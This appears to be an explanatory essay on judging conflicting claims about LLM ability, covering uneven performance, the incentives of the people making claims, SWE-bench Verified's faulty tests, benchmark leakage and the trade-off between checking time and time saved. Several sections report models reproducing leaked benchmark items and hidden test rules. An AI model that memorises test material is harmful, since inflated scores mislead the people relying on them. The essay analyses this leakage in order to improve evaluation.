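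Makers of a technology may also be poor judges of it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers, and found that they were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also had difficulty separating makers from users. That distinction is also hard to draw at an AI laboratory, where a researcher may use Claude to write the code that trains the next Claude. So how closely someone works with a technology isn't a safe guide to whether to believe them about it.

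### Different tasks and different models

People also disagree because LLMs are good at some tasks and bad at others that look no harder. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a jagged frontier in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On a set of 18 tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. But they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer another task correctly, where the right answer depended on details in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet.

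Both kinds of task would have looked like ordinary consulting to an outsider. Consultants would have recommended GPT-4 if they had done only the first kind and warned against it if they had done only the second. GPT-4 is now an old model. Its successors have different strengths and weaknesses, but their performance is still uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's mixed results showed.

Models have improved unevenly, with especially large gains in programming. Willison (2026) quotes an April post in which Karpathy says this is because code is easy to check during training and because business customers pay more for programming, which leads companies to assign more of their staff to it. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly for advice and letters is therefore right to report slower progress than a programmer would.

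They may also be using a much worse model. Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode, which people might expect to be its cleverest part, ran on a model from the GPT-4o era and gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. In the month he wrote this, a programmer with an expensive subscription could leave OpenAI's Codex to reorganise a whole code base for an hour. The programmer and a voice mode user would both have said they were using OpenAI's AI.

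Several small disadvantages in how a model is tested can combine into a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) imagine nine differences between a casual test and the best available set-up, such as an older model, a cheaper version, no tools or no written reasoning. If each difference reduced the model's performance by 5%, all nine together would leave 63% of it. If each reduced it by 10%, they would leave 39%. These figures are only illustrations, because real differences overlap and one can make up for another.

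Results also depend on the user's skill, since a practised user gives an agent a way to test its work and starts again when the agent goes wrong. But a company deciding whether to buy the tool for 500 people needs to know what its average employee will get out of it, which may be much less than its best employee gets.

The first reports on a new model tend to come from enthusiasts, which was Marcus's complaint about Astra. He expects their excitement to fade, as he thinks it often has before. A reader can allow for this by waiting a few weeks for reports from people the company did not choose.

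### What each side stands to gain

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so their wealth depends partly on whether investors believe LLMs will keep improving. LeCun needs investors to believe in an alternative to LLMs. Marcus has no comparable company to promote, but his reputation depends partly on the symbolic methods he has long advocated. Translators and illustrators have reason to hope that the models disappoint, while consultants who teach companies to use agents have reason to hope that they succeed.

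How readily a person praises new models affects how much a reader can learn from that person's claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. Suppose an enthusiast praises 95% of good new models and 75% of poor ones, and complains about the rest. The enthusiast is only about 1.3 times as likely to praise a good model as a poor one (95 divided by 75). A sceptic who praises 40% of good models and 5% of poor ones is 8 times as likely to praise a good one, so the sceptic's praise is stronger evidence that a model is good. The enthusiast's complaints are more informative than the sceptic's, because the enthusiast is 5 times as likely to complain about a poor model as a good one, while the sceptic is only about 1.6 times as likely.

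Statements against the speaker's interest are worth looking for. LeCun's remark that LLMs work very well for programming is better evidence than the same remark from Altman. Similarly, if Amodei said that some ability had stopped improving, that would be better evidence than if LeCun said it.

### What one success or failure can prove

One verified success shows that LLMs can do a task, and one failure shows that they can't always do it, but neither shows how often they succeed.

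A success must also match the claim it is used to refute. Alpöge's proof refutes the claim that an LLM could not help to prove a famous conjecture, but not the claim that an LLM could not do so without an expert's guidance. Failed tests are limited evidence too, because a model can fail to display an ability that it turns out to have under other conditions, as Apple's puzzles showed.

People who use a model for work need to know how often it succeeds, and they tend to judge this from too few cases. If a model has done a job ten times without a mistake, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because a model with that rate would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time. Users would need to see about 300 successes in a row to conclude, by the same standard, that the rate is above 99%.

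Examples that spread online are even less useful for estimating how often models do well or badly. If people asked chatbots a billion questions a day and one answer in 100,000 were absurd, there would be 10,000 absurd answers a day. That would be more than enough to convince somebody's followers that the models are idiotic, and the same number of astonishingly good answers could convince them that the models are brilliant.

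### Tests that measure something else

A benchmark avoids some of these problems because it has a fixed set of tasks and counts the failures. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers usually report a score as if it were the ability in the benchmark's name, and the two are not the same. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on LLM benchmarks and drew up a checklist to help developers establish construct validity.

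SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for a year and a half, shows how much can go wrong with such tests. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, but the best model did not necessarily fail to fix the remaining fifth of the bugs.

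OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's earlier model o3 had not consistently solved. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs to bugs that the model had not been asked to fix.

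These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might score only about 84% without lucky guesses. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its written reasoning drew on Django's release notes for the name of an option that the hidden tests required but the description did not. The flawed problems made scores too low, and knowledge from outside the descriptions made them too high, but nobody knows the size of either error.

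The audit would also have missed fixes that wrongly passed, because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the bug report or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of the successful fixes on SWE-bench. The remedy is to have people examine a sample of passes as well as failures before relying on the score.

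### Tests whose answers have leaked

Companies train models on much of the internet, where many benchmarks can be found. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the official solutions and the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Apple's researchers had turned into templates.

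The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. But this adjustment is too harsh to estimate ability, because a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to work it out. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions without a detected leak, compared with 92% of those with one. It also solved all six HumanEval problems that had no detected leak. Perhaps it can solve such problems without having seen them, or perhaps some leaks went undetected, since the researchers counted only complete matches.

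New or altered questions are a better way to find out. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks might simply be harder, which somebody could check by giving both versions to programmers who have seen neither. Kimi also stayed ahead on the altered tasks, so its advantage over DeepSeek did not come only from remembering the originals.

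Kimi's answers to a question about its instructions are more direct evidence that it had seen some hidden tests. One task is to write a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions give no ranges for the singers' voices. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden tests check. Such ranges are fairly conventional, so Kimi could have guessed them. But it listed apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

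*Cross-Context Verification* proposes another check: giving the model the same problem in several separate sessions. A model that has memorised a solution should produce nearly the same one every time. A model might also do this because the problem has only one sensible solution, so the check works best on problems that programmers would solve in many different ways.

### Tests of models that people no longer use

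A sound test can still mislead if a newer model has replaced the one it tested. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would not have helped much, because for 80.6% of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that by mid-2026, the average medical LLM study appeared about a year and a half after the release of the newest model family it named.

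Papers often draw broader conclusions than their tests support. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about particular models. Only 18.4% of the full papers give the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models state whether written reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary study in which a small, cheap model without tools does badly at clinical diagnosis. The abstract says that LLMs fail at diagnosis, a newspaper repeats it, and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably concludes that no model can do it.

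However, an old result may still be correct, because a newer model may have the same weakness. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say which results would change with a newer model. If researchers publish the exact model, settings and questions they used, somebody else can rerun the test on a newer model in an afternoon.

### Reports with missing or unnoticed failures

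The most common fault in users' reports is that users choose which examples to include. They remember the time an agent helped them finish a project and forget the four times they gave up on the agent. OpenAI reduced this bias in October by disclosing roughly how many mathematical problems it had tried. Individuals can do something similar by choosing their next 20 tasks in advance, trying the model on all of them and recording every result.

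Users also misjudge how much time they save, as METR's first trial showed. Researchers can address this by timing the work and randomly choosing which tasks allow AI. Even then, the finished work may differ. Some participants in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they could use AI. A fair comparison would have someone judge the results without knowing which were produced with AI.

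The hardest thing for users to notice is that they have missed some of a model's mistakes. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of LLMs' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 answers right and the user spots 5 of the 15 mistakes. The user will honestly report that the model is right 95% of the time. To look for missed mistakes, the user could pick 20 of the answers at random and check them thoroughly. That sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the 15 wrong answers.

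Steyvers also thinks models can help by explaining their answers in ways that show how uncertain they are. People would then know which answers to check first, though they would still have to check them.

### When checking takes longer than the work

Two careful people can use the same model on equally difficult tasks and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. Instructing the model takes 3 minutes, and it is right 90% of the time. The user checks every answer, catches every mistake, and does the task by hand when the model gets it wrong. If checking takes 5 minutes, the average time is:

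3 + 5 + (0.1 × 30) = 11 minutes

If checking takes 25 minutes, it is:

3 + 25 + (0.1 × 30) = 31 minutes

The first user, who might be a programmer who can run a good set of tests, saves almost 32 hours over 100 tasks. The second loses an hour and 40 minutes, and would be right to call the model worthless for saving time. This user might be a lawyer who has to read every case the model cites.

In general, the model saves time if instructing it and checking its answer take less than p × h in total, where p is the chance that the answer is right and h is the time the task takes by hand. With a five-minute check, the model breaks even if it is right 27% of the time. With a 25-minute check, it has to be right more than 93% of the time to save any. So a model that fails most of a benchmark can still be useful to someone who checks its answers in five minutes, while one that passes 90% can be useless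 to someone who needs 25.

A model's usefulness also depends on the user's expertise. Someone who can do the task by hand in 8 minutes would need an average of 8.8 minutes with the model, even with the five-minute check. An expert and a slower colleague could therefore give different but accurate reports of the same tool.

The second user could also stop checking. Each task would then take 3 minutes, but one answer in ten would contain an unnoticed mistake. If fixing each mistake later took less than 270 minutes, skipping the check would still be faster on average than working by hand. That might be sensible for a first draft of an internal memo, but it would be reckless for a court filing, where the harm from one invented case can far outweigh the time saved on all the other filings.

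### Questions for any report or test

The same questions are useful for weighing evidence from either side. The table applies them to one user report and one test result. The report comes from a programmer in METR's second trial who said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The test result is the 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified, which a sceptic might describe as a failure to fix one real bug in five.

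| Question | "2 hours instead of 20" | "Fails one real bug in five" |
|---|---|---|
| Which model, when, and with what tools? | Unnamed tools of late 2025 or early 2026 | The best score as of February 2026, since overtaken by newer models |
| What did it have to do? | Tasks in open-source projects | Fix bugs so that hidden tests pass |
| Who chose the cases? | The programmer, who was describing the most favourable ones | Software engineers, who picked 500 from 1,699 |
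| How many attempts failed? | Unknown | About 96 of 500 |
| Could it have seen the answers? | Unlikely for work that nobody had done yet | Yes, at least some of them |
| Who checked the results? | Probably only the programmer | An automatic test, later shown to reject correct fixes |
| What is the comparison? | The programmer's guess about working by hand | A perfect score, which may be out of reach |
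| Does the speaker gain from being believed? | Not obviously | A sceptic might; OpenAI, which found the faults, had created the benchmark |

The programmer's remark is good evidence that AI greatly speeds up some tasks, at least in the programmer's view, because the perceived speedup affected which tasks they were willing to submit. But nobody timed the 20 hours, so the remark only weakly supports a tenfold gain, and it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

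The sceptic's claim is weaker than it looks because most of the best model's failures could be due to faulty tests. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, and the model failed only about 96. But some models had also seen some of the answers, so the true failure rate on new bugs could just as well be higher than one in five. To measure that rate, someone would have to collect bugs from after the model's training, write new tests for them, and ask programmers to check both the fixes that passed and the ones that failed.
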